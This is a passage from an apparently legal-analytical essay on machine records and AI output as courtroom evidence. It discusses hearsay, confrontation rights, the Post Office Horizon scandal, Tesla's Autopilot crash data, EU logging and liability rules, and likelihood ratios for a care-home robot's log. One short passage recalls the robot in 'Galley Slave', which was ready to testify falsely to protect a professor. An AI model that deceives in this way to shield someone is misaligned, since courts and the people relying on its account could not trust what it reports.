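Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes a solution that would cover those sentences. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the abstract of his forthcoming article. Bellin thinks existing rules mostly deal well with experts' use of AI and with evidence forged using AI. He sees a gap when an ordinary witness repeats what an AI system "told" her. In his example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

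If a colleague had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally keep it out of evidence. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. This wouldn't exclude all of them, because hearsay law has many exceptions, which he argues suit AI surprisingly well.

Courts admit many business records under an existing exception because an organisation makes them routinely, close to the event, and relies on them in its ordinary work. In the care home, entries that the robot wrote every night and that staff used to plan the next day might qualify by analogy. An account that the manager requested after the scald, with a lawsuit in view, would have a weaker claim to the exception. The distinction makes sense for machines too, since a request made after an accident can give a model cues about the answer its reader hopes for.

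The strongest objection to Bellin's proposal comes from the purpose of the hearsay rule. Furman explains the committee's view that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which an AI process can't undergo. The manager can call the nurse to testify about a hearsay remark, but has no witness to call for the robot's sentence. Bellin's proposal would then depend almost entirely on the hearsay exceptions, which Roth regards as largely without empirical support. A model's nightly records might also all satisfy the business-records exception and still be wrong, because a routine leads to corrections only if somebody notices the errors.

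On the other hand, courts already have to decide which statements by absent or dead people they can trust without cross-examination, so the lack of a witness isn't unique to machines. Bellin's proposal would also require the party who wants to use the robot's statement to justify it, even when the statement sounds too simple to need an expert. But the proposal would still need a definition of AI, so it would face the same problem that troubled the panels in Boston.

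### Whether a defendant can confront a machine

In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution also gives the accused the right to be confronted with "the witnesses against him". Roth argues that a machine can be a witness in this sense, even though the argument that machine output isn't hearsay, because no person made the statement, seems to imply that there is no witness to confront. She says the right should guarantee a meaningful chance to challenge the machine's credibility. Access to its software and earlier outputs could serve that purpose better than a face-to-face meeting.

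The dispute matters more as software takes over work that people used to do. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic expert testified to a positive drug test based on the work of an analyst who did not testify. The Supreme Court held that telling the jury about the absent analyst's statements violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses, even if the expert presented them only as the basis for an opinion. If a laboratory replaces that analyst with a program, and a program can't be a witness, the defendant loses the constitutional objection even though the jury knows no more about how the result was produced.

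Roth's view is hard to limit. If every machine whose measurements were used against a defendant counted as a witness, prosecutors might have to disclose how every clock and thermometer works. Her focus on meaningful challenge offers one answer, since a defendant can test a clock without seeing its design. But courts would still have to decide how much access defendants need to each kind of machine.

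The right also protects only the accused, and only against evidence for the prosecution. If prosecutors charged the carer and relied on the robot's account, she could argue that the right applied. If she relied on the diary to clear herself, neither the prosecutors nor the scalded resident would have a matching right to confront it. The rules on reliability and hearsay matter most for a diary that favours the operator, because both sides can use them.

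### Drowsiness alerts in Swiss and German courts

*Robot Testimony?*, by Silverman, Arnold and Gless, considers how courts in Switzerland and Germany might handle a machine's judgement about a person. It begins with a collision, reported in 2016, between a sports car and a motor scooter, which seriously injured the scooter's rider. Swiss prosecutors charged the car's driver with driving while unfit. He denied noticing that he was too tired to drive, but the prosecutors argued that he should have known, because the car's assistance systems had alerted him several times. He accepted a penalty without a full trial, so no court tested the alerts. The chapter then works through a hypothetical trial in which a court would test them.

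Silverman and colleagues divide the data into three kinds. Raw data are the first digital form of a physical quantity, such as the speed at which each wheel turns. Measurement data are calculated from raw data by a known method, such as a car's speed calculated by averaging its four wheel speeds. Evaluative data are the machine's assessments of its surroundings, such as a judgement that the driver is drowsy.

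An expert can, in principle, recalculate the car's speed from the wheel speeds, but can't fully reconstruct the drowsiness alert. The system doesn't store everything it measured about the driver's eyelids, posture and steering, and part of its method comes from machine learning. It may also have learned to recognise drowsiness from drivers whose eyes droop only when they are tired, and so misclassify someone whose eyes always droop. Manufacturers design these systems to make driving safer, not to produce evidence, and have considerable freedom to choose when the alert sounds.

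Prosecutors might offer the same alert as proof that the driver was drowsy, which depends on the system being right about him, or as proof that he had received a warning. In Roth's terms, the second use depends much less on the machine's credibility, because a driver who hears a warning has a reason to consider stopping even if the warning later proves false. Prosecutors would still need to show that the alert had sounded and that he could have noticed it.

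To keep these conclusions apart, Silverman and colleagues adopt three levels from forensic science:

1. At the source level, the expert establishes what relevant data exist and what values they contain.
2. At the activity level, the expert compares how well the findings fit each side's account of events, such as a sleepy driver or a false alarm.
3. At the offence level, the court decides whether the driver was legally unfit to drive. The expert's role has ended by then.

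Courts in both countries expect experts to express the comparison at the activity level as something like a likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alert sounds on 60% of journeys by drowsy drivers and 10% of journeys by rested ones. The ratio is

0.60 / 0.10 = 6

so the alert gives moderate support to the prosecution. But suppose this driver's eyelids set off the alert on half of his journeys even when he is rested. The ratio for him is

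0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2

and the same alert is almost worthless as proof that he was tired. An average from the manufacturer's tests wouldn't reveal the difference, because the systems apparently have no baseline for the individual driver.

The method would require experts to read more than the final alert. They should establish which data they can access, document every step from retrieval to courtroom, and enable a second expert to repeat the analysis and get the same result. This last step is difficult when the system has stored only some of its inputs. Silverman and colleagues contrast such a system with a radar gun, for which the defence can inspect the full series of measurements and a court can ask for a second record, such as a video of the road.

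In the care home case, the bumper entry would be raw data, the calculated speed would be measurement data, and the phrase "light contact" would be evaluative. At the source level, an expert could confirm that the log contained no override. At the activity level, the expert would have to compare the possibility that nobody pressed the panel with the possibility that somebody pressed it and the signal bypassed the recorder. If the panel was not connected to the recorder, the log would be empty in both cases. At the offence level, the court would consider the carer's conduct as a whole, including whether the tea was too hot to send.

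Another limit of the drowsiness system is that it normally stores data only when it issues an alert. A driver who wanted to prove that he was fit to drive would therefore have only the absence of alerts as evidence, which could also mean that the system was switched off, had a fault, or failed to detect drowsiness.

The European approach differs from the American proposals mainly in the stage at which the output is tested. Under Rule 707, the judge would decide whether a jury may see the output. Swiss and German procedure relies more on the court's own assessment of evidence, with help from an expert. This lets a court give a weak alert a little weight, but it demands more from judges who may know little about software. Silverman and colleagues want legislation to set clearer standards for such evidence. Even without it, they argue, a court can't simply accept the car's output about the driver,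 because assessing the evidence is the court's own task.

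## Presuming that the machine worked, and getting hold of its records

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly when it produced a piece of evidence, which is more trust than Silverman and colleagues would allow. Anyone who disagrees has to give the court a reason for doubt. The Ministry of Justice, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), sums up the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it isn't. The rule did the most harm in the prosecutions of people who ran local post offices, whose accounts came from a faulty computer system called Horizon.

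### How the presumption replaced section 69

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to put the burden on the party who wanted to rely on a computer-produced document. That party first had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

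This requirement was easier to meet than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, a store detective testified that the shop's till rolls showed no sale of the goods. The House of Lords held that she could also vouch for the tills, because she knew how they worked, and that the prosecution didn't need a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. Parliament did so in 1999, and since 2000 courts have applied the common-law presumption instead. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who thinks the Commission made two false assumptions: that most computer errors are obvious to the person using the computer, and that most come from what that person typed. If both were true, the presumption would do little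 harm, because the accused would usually have noticed the fault and could describe it to the court. The Post Office had supported the repeal when the Commission consulted on it.

According to the ministry, an accused person need only show that the software may not have been working correctly, and the party relying on the evidence must then prove that it was. An accused who says only that the figures must be wrong gives the court little evidence of a fault. A list of faults reported by other users would be much better, as would testimony from an engineer who had seen the fault happen, but the organisation that runs the system usually controls access to both.

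The presumption helps whoever offers the record. If English prosecutors charged the carer over the scald, her lawyers would rely on "no override received", and the prosecution would have to raise doubt about whether the machine worked. It could do so by showing that the wall panel's signal bypassed the diary. A court might then have to decide whether that counts as a malfunction, since the robot was working as its maker had built it.

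### What the Horizon accounts showed

Sub-postmasters run branch post offices, often inside their own shops. From 2000 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal described how the system led to prosecutions.

Horizon recorded every transaction at a branch and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should be holding. At the end of each trading period, the sub-postmaster compared the calculated amount with the cash actually there:

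shortfall = cash that Horizon calculated − cash in the branch

A shortfall of £500 might mean that £500 had gone missing, or that Horizon had recorded a £500 deposit twice, making the calculated amount too high when nobody had lost anything. The shortfall is the same in both cases, but the Post Office treated an unexplained shortfall as missing money and blamed the sub-postmaster for dishonesty or at least carelessness.

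Horizon gave sub-postmasters no way to dispute a figure. They could ring a helpline, but the Post Office still treated the shortfall as a debt, and they couldn't start a new trading period without completing a statement. Some paid with savings or borrowed money. Others hid the gap by falsifying the accounts, which was a crime whether or not the shortfall was real. Investigators who later found the false entries could easily take them as a sign of theft.

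Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) gives a higher total, over 900 wrongful prosecutions, probably because it includes cases that other authorities brought.

### Faults and remote access

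About 580 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office in the High Court. Mr Justice Fraser gave his main findings about the Horizon system in December 2019, in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). As the Court of Appeal recounts, he identified 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts and found evidence of lasting effects from 22 of them. He called the original version of Horizon "not remotely robust". The online version that replaced it in 2010 was slightly better but still had many faults, and neither version alerted sub-postmasters to them.

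People other than the sub-postmasters saw some of the faults. Around 2000, branches reported "phantom sales" that nobody had made. Royal Mail engineers visited one branch and saw the phantom transactions themselves. Fujitsu still concluded that the operator was at fault and its product was not, which Fraser found "simply and entirely unsupportable".

In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that was affecting about 40 branches. The bug could make a branch's books appear to balance when the branch had a loss or a gain. A note considered at the meeting set out three possible responses and the risk of each. Fujitsu could write a correcting value into the branch's account, but this might lead to questions about "tampering". It could correct the error through the usual refund process, which might reveal that Horizon could lose data. Or the Post Office could write off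 the losses and leave the branch data wrong, though some branches might be owed money. The note also listed a possible effect on legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data.

Fraser also found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster (SPM) knowing. If it inserted one, he found, "this would look as though the SPM had done it". So although Horizon had no motive to incriminate anyone, the accounts failed as evidence at three of the five steps: Horizon could have incorrect information about a branch, someone outside the branch could change the record, and a shortfall didn't show that anyone had stolen anything.

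### Why the accused couldn't get the error logs

The information that could have displaced the presumption did exist, but sub-postmasters could see only the branch accounts.

| Record | What it contained | Who held it | What happened in the prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch accounts | The cash and stock that Horizon calculated | The branch and the Post Office | The Post Office relied on them |
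| Audit data | Every keystroke at the branch's terminals | Fujitsu | Some of the accused asked for it |
| Fault reports, called PEAKs | Problems that the helpline passed to Fujitsu's investigators | Fujitsu | No known disclosure |
| Known Error Log | A higher-level record of faults | Fujitsu | No known disclosure |

The Post Office's contract entitled it to any information about Horizon that Fujitsu held. But obtaining audit data took time and money, and in disputes the Post Office consulted its own management data, which Fraser found confusing, contradictory and sometimes wrong. He accepted that the Post Office didn't need the audit data for every correction, but he could think of no sensible reason not to consult it when a sub-postmaster disputed the accounts.

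Because the Post Office brought the prosecutions itself, it had a prosecutor's legal duty to disclose material that might undermine its case or help the accused. A list of known faults in the system that produced the main evidence is plainly such material. The Court of Appeal reviewed 42 of the prosecutions and knew of none in which the Post Office had disclosed a fault report or error log.

An internal report from August 2010 helps to explain the silence. In it, Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, considered whether to commission an independent review of Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that if it appeared to doubt its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". He also cited the record of prosecutions as evidence that the sub-postmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. This was circular, because the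 Post Office had relied on Horizon to obtain the convictions.

The presumption that Horizon worked made its records harder to challenge. An accused sub-postmaster needed evidence of faults before the Post Office had to prove that the system was working, and the Post Office controlled access to that evidence.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions. According to Guildhall Chambers, it did so both because a fair trial had been impossible and because the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. The other three appeals failed because the court found that those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's data. In 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash most of the remaining convictions all at once.

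### Whether to keep the presumption

The strongest reason for the presumption is the number of cases that involve computers. The Ministry of Justice points out that computer evidence is common in cases of fraud and serious sexual offences, and in the very large number of driving prosecutions. If section 69 returned unchanged, it could cover every text message and email. Prosecutors would have to prove that ordinary devices had worked even when nobody had reason to doubt them, and courts might run short of experts.

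Most computers are right most of the time, as defenders of the presumption can also argue, but this doesn't show that they are right in the cases that reach court. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches each complete 12 statements a year, and that a bug produces a false shortfall in one statement out of 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls among 120,000 statements, so the system avoids this error 99.99% of the time. If thefts cause another 12 shortfalls, half of all the shortfalls are false. A prosecutor who investigates only shortfalls would then be looking at records that are wrong half the time, so the overall success rate is almost no help in deciding whether a particular sub-postmaster is guilty.

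Bringing back section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters either. The Post Office maintained for years that Horizon was robust, and after *Shephard* it might have satisfied a court by calling a witness who knew the system and said it worked. According to Legal Cheek, the ministry also cautions that changing the evidence rules wouldn't deal with deliberate failures to disclose.

A better reform might therefore make the presumption depend on disclosure. A party could still rely on the presumption for an ordinary device, but if the other side disputed the output of a complex system, the party would first have to hand over the list of known faults and a record of who could change the data. Companies that maintain large systems normally keep such records, so this would take much less work than proving that the system worked. The reform would still fail if the company left a fault off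 the list or if nobody had discovered the fault.

From January 21 to April 15, 2025, the ministry asked for views on the presumption. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, and leaving out evidence that a device merely captures or records. The reform would cover accounting programs and automated reports based on entries in a hospital's handheld devices, but not text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts or reports of the data on a phone.

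This boundary works for a text message, which the phone only passes on. It is harder to defend for a breathalyser, because software calculates the alcohol level from a sensor's signal. In the care home, the reform would probably cover the robot's written summary but not the bumper entry. A single printed diary could contain both, so the court would have to sort the entries before it knew which rule applied to each.

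The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but by September 2026 its page still showed no outcome, and the presumption remains in force. The government has moved faster on disclosure. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announces plans to let police use AI to review and summarise evidence, because the average fraud case now contains over 4 million documents. This could help the police find a relevant error log, but they could also miss one if an AI-written summary leaves out the important entry and no person opens the original.

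### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows how an injured person can struggle to get a machine's records even when the law does not presume that the machine worked. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo and, by his account, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent to look for a phone he had dropped. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and crashed into a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

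After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally gathers its camera and sensor data into a package called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video of what the car detected and was planning to do. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family began asking for these data in May 2023. The federal court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts that Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Tesla had searched its indexes for the car's computer and for the trip, found no entry in either, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

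This was the same mistake as reading too much into the care-home robot's "0 entries". The search could have come up empty because the car had sent nothing, or because of an indexing fault or a deletion.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept for five years. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected that starting it could overwrite the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy of its contents instead, and within minutes he found the snapshot's data, which the car had marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its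 servers all along.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it, and some evidence supported them. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. A Tesla technician had said that he never switched on the Autopilot computer when a police investigator brought it in, but the company withdrew that account after finding evidence against it.

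Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. She called its failure to find them negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing them. But she refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment, partly because the plaintiffs had received everything three months before the trial. Tesla's intentions hardly mattered to the plaintiffs' access. If the company had made an honest mistake and the police had thrown the computer away, the plaintiffs would still have gone without the snapshot.

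The recovered data made it possible to answer some questions precisely. In the video, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a constant 62 miles per hour, or about 91 feet a second, it would have reached the vehicle about 1.9 seconds after detecting it and the pedestrian about 1.3 seconds after. The plaintiffs also argued that the radar had detected the SUV from over 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away.

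Both sides then used the same data. Tesla's lawyer said the data showed that McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the data showed that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both claims could be true, and no sensor reading could determine how to divide the blame between a distracted driver and the company that designed the system.

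In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share of the compensation $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict and called the dispute over the data an "irrelevant issue". An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a significant effect on the jury. If so, the snapshot's absence hurt Tesla in a way that its contents might not have.

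Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' reply in September. The appeal was still open on November 9, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's argument that the court should set the verdict aside because McGee's recklessness had caused the crash.

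The plaintiffs had an advantage that the sub-postmasters lacked, because the police had kept a physical copy of the record outside the company's control. Future plaintiffs may not be able to get data this way. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could no longer extract it from a similar car.

### European duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act is meant to ensure that a log exists. Its main logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI in certain sensitive uses and in some products that already need safety checks.

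Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. For most systems, though, the article doesn't list specific fields. An override of a robot's speed limit seems relevant to risk, but a maker and a regulator could disagree about whether the log must include the wall panel.

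Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs that it controls, and Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on the operator, which the act calls the "deployer". Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The act also lets authorities demand logs from the maker, but these articles don't give an injured person or an accused employee a right to see them.

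Six months is short compared with the time a lawsuit can take. Benavides's family sued nearly two years after the crash, and the lawyers first asked for the data two years after that. A company that had heard of no accident and deleted its logs after six months might comply with the minimum and still have no logs when the dispute began. A care home should therefore copy the whole log as soon as someone is hurt, without waiting for a claim.

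These duties don't apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, a robot that only carries drinks might not count as high-risk, depending on what its AI controls and which product-safety rules apply to it.

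### When withholding evidence counts against the maker

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a more direct way to get evidence. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes both easier to prove.

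A claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has, and can require the maker to present it in an understandable form. This would help with raw sensor data, which even the exoskeleton investigators struggled to read. The maker can similarly ask for evidence from the claimant.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

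- the maker fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

The directive's introductory text applies the second of these to a product that lacks a logging function required by law, so a maker can't benefit from the lack of records by leaving the function out. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

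The directive reverses the effect that missing evidence has under the English presumption. A sub-postmaster who couldn't get Horizon's error logs had no way to challenge the figures, whereas under the directive a maker who withholds such logs may lose the case. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the maker's disposal, so if a maker had lawfully deleted a log before anyone complained, a court might not treat its absence as a failure to disclose.

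The scalded resident could use the directive against the robot's maker. If she got an order for the design documents, she might learn that the wall panel was never connected to the diary. But the night's log may be on the care home's computers, and the directive is mainly about makers, so she might need other national rules to obtain it. The directive wouldn't help the carer, because she is defending herself against an accusation, not claiming compensation for a defective product.

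### A defendant's access to machines that might clear them

Roth's proposals are closer to what the carer needs. She recommends pretrial access to a machine's earlier outputs and source code, among other safeguards. American law already gives the defence the earlier statements of a prosecution witness, so that lawyers can look for contradictions. A machine's earlier outputs can serve the same purpose. If the robot had reported "no override received" on nights when staff admitted using the panel, both the carer's opponents and the court would want to know.

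She also wants defendants to have access to machines that might clear them, even if the prosecution doesn't plan to use them. A defendant may believe that the police laboratory's program would exclude him as a source of DNA, but be unable to buy or run it himself. If only the prosecution can use the program, the court will hear about its results mainly when they help the prosecution. A care home that holds a robot's log has the same power over an employee, since it could produce the log only when the entries implicated the carer.

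Companies object that such access would expose their trade secrets to competitors and might discourage developers from investing in tools that a court could force them to reveal. American courts have disagreed about how much weight to give this objection. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the same program's code, under a protective order that limited what the defence's experts could do with it.

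The New Jersey approach seems better when a person's liberty depends on the result. A protective order greatly reduces the commercial risk of disclosing the code, whereas without disclosure a wrongly convicted defendant may never discover what the code would have shown. But defendants shouldn't get the source code automatically, because other information is often more useful. In the Horizon cases, the error logs would have helped an accused sub-postmaster more quickly than millions of lines of code. With the care-home robot, an engineer could press the wall panel and see whether an entry appeared, without reading any code.

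Privacy is a separate objection, which may have more force because the people it protects aren't parties to the dispute. The robot's log shows, for example, when other residents were awake and what help they needed. In the United States, privacy law can also let the prosecution get records that the defense can't. Police with a warrant can obtain the contents of a person's messages from a technology company, but in *Facebook v. Wint* (2019) the highest court of the District of Columbia held that Facebook could not release them in response to a defendant's subpoena.

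The care home could remove residents' names and disclose only the hours around the accident. A Merkle tree would let an expert confirm that a disclosed entry was original without seeing the others. But the carer wants to establish that there was no override, which no single entry can prove. Someone has to search the whole period, including the evening before, when a colleague could have changed the speed limit. The court could appoint an independent expert to search the full log in confidence and report only the entries about overrides and speed.

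To test a language model's summary, the experts would also need the version of the model that wrote it, because rerunning a different version with an override added to the records wouldn't be a fair test. The maker may have replaced that version by the time of the trial, or may refuse access to it, as OpenAI did when it restricted the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Articles 19 and 26(6) wouldn't prevent this, because they require companies to keep the logs but not the model.

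## When a record clears the operator

Suppose the carer gets the independent search she needs. The expert goes through the full log, including the evening shift, and finds no override. How much this should help her depends on how likely the log would be to show no override even if she had given one.

### How much a clean diary counts for

A likelihood ratio compares the chance of a piece of evidence under two rival accounts. For the diary, it is

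ratio = P(diary shows no override | none given) / P(diary shows no override | one given)

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that when nobody gives an override, the diary shows none 99% of the time, and the other 1% are false entries, perhaps from a sticking button. Suppose also that when somebody does give an override, the diary misses it 5% of the time. The ratio is

0.99 / 0.05 ≈ 20

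To apply the ratio, a person takes the odds they would have given on an override before seeing the diary and divides them by 20. Someone who started at even odds would end at 1 to 20, or about a 5% chance that the carer gave an override.

If the diary misses 30% of overrides, the ratio falls to

0.99 / 0.30 = 3.3

and the remaining chance rises to about 23%. The diary would contain the same words in both cases, so reading it more closely wouldn't reveal which ratio applies.

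The result also depends on the other evidence. If two residents had heard the robot racing down the corridor, a reasonable person might begin well above even odds.

| Chance of an override before seeing the diary | Chance afterwards, if the diary misses 5% | Chance afterwards, if it misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 23% |
| 90% | 31% | 73% |

An expert on the robot has no special knowledge of what the residents heard, so the starting odds are a matter for the court.

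### Why missed overrides set the limit

Let *q* be the chance that the diary looks clean although somebody gave an override. The top of the ratio can't be more than 100%, so

ratio ≤ 1 / *q*

If *q* is 5%, the ratio for a clean diary cannot exceed 20, however good the recorder is otherwise. Eliminating every false entry would raise the ratio only from 19.8 to 20, whereas halving *q* would double it.

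As with Horizon, a high overall success rate is little help here. If staff overrode the robot on one night in a hundred, a diary that never recorded any overrides would be right on 99% of nights, but its ratio would be 1, so it would provide no evidence either way.

Failures of candour, knowledge, completeness and integrity can all raise *q*. An engineer can measure some of them by overriding the robot repeatedly and counting how many overrides the diary records. About 60 tests without a miss would give 95% confidence that the recorder misses fewer than 5% of overrides. But the tests have to cover every control that staff use, including the wall panel.

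Such tests can't measure what a person might do to the record afterwards. Suppose that the recorder misses 5% of overrides, that the carer knows the administrator's password, and that there is a one in four chance she would delete an override if she had given one. Then

*q* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 29%

and the ratio drops from about 20 to 3.4. The password doesn't affect the top of the ratio, because a carer who gave no override has nothing to delete. An innocent carer is therefore worse off for having had access to the log, unless somebody outside the home holds a hash that shows it is unaltered.

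If the manager were the only person with the password, the clean diary would help her more. He accuses her of giving an override, so he has little reason to remove an entry that would prove it, though he might if he feared the home would be liable.

The robot in "Galley Slave" is at the other extreme. It was ready to clear the professor because it wanted to protect him. It would have given much the same testimony whether he was guilty or innocent, so the ratio would have been close to 1.

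The same diary is much better at showing that somebody gave an override than that nobody did. With the original figures, an override entry is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 times as likely if there was an override as if there wasn't. Even if the diary misses 30% of overrides, the ratio is still 70. Faults that hide overrides greatly weaken a clean diary as evidence, but they hardly weaken an entry that does appear. The entry still wouldn't show who gave the override.

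### Twelve steps in *State v. Burch*

In a Wisconsin murder case, a step counter helped clear one man and was later used as evidence against another. Nicole VanderHeyden died in May 2016, and the police at first suspected her boyfriend, Douglass Detrie. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. George Steven Burch* (2021), his Fitbit Flex, a wristband that counts steps, logged only 12 steps during the hours of her death, which was one reason investigators stopped focusing on him. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Evidence from Fitbit device is admissible without expert testimony on foundation, reliability* (2021) explains that so few steps did not fit the other evidence of how the killer had moved.

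Investigators later matched DNA on VanderHeyden's sock to George Burch. Google location data placed his phone at a bar she had visited, near her home, at the site where her body lay, and at the motorway ramp where her clothes were found. Burch testified that he had been with her, lost consciousness, and woke to find her dead and Detrie pointing a gun at him. He said Detrie then forced him to move the body. The step count contradicted this story, in which Detrie was on his feet and giving orders. The jury convicted Burch.

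Burch argued that the prosecution should have called an expert to show that the Fitbit was reliable. The trial judge admitted the step count without one, but excluded the device's sleep data. He compared the Fitbit to a watch or a speedometer, which people understand well enough without knowing how the parts work. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his decision. It also accepted a sworn statement from Fitbit that the records were true copies, and left the jury to decide how far to trust the data.

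Justice Ann Walsh Bradley dissented. The prosecution's witness, a computer analyst from the sheriff's office, did not know the device's error rate, whether anyone could edit its data, or whether it would register steps when nobody was wearing it. Bradley also cited a review of 67 studies that found Fitbits were likely to count steps with acceptable accuracy only about half the time.

The review's finding is less damaging to this evidence than it sounds, because a counter that missed one step in five might fail an accuracy test but could still distinguish 12 steps from several hundred. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a person who had moved around as the killer did would have only 12 steps on record. That could happen if he had taken the wristband off, if he was carrying something and his arms moved too little for the wristband to detect his steps, or if somebody had changed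 the data.

The witness's gaps were serious because they concerned exactly these possibilities. Twelve steps can safely be treated as better evidence than none only if somebody knows how the device behaves when nobody is wearing it, because the reasoning assumes that a wristband lying on a table records nothing. If one killer in ten (an invented figure) would have left his wristband at home, the ratio could not exceed 10. A ratio of that size is a good reason for detectives to look at other suspects, but it is weak support for a murder conviction without evidence such as the DNA and the phone's location.

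### What the records showed in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, whose job was to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. She and Uber were both operators of the car, and Uber had also built its driving system.

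Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The car's forward-facing video seemed to support her, because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, but the video made the road look darker than it was. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a test at the site in which a police officer in the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what to look for, so a driver at normal speed would probably notice less. Investigators at the site still found that the street lighting was good enough to see Herzberg's path.

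Sheila Polk, a county prosecutor who reviewed the case, similarly wrote in a letter that the video "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred" and recommended that an expert analyze what the driver should have seen (Polk, 2019). Although nobody had altered the video, it could have helped to clear Vasquez for the wrong reason.

Other records counted against her. Video from a camera facing the driver showed her looking down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. A streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

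The streaming records don't prove that she was watching. ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* reports that her lawyers said she was following work messages on her work phone. The bottom of the console, where she had put a phone before setting off, was outside the camera's view, so the footage couldn't show what was on the screen. She was looking away from the road either way, but Uber would share more of the blame if it expected its drivers to read messages while supervising the car.

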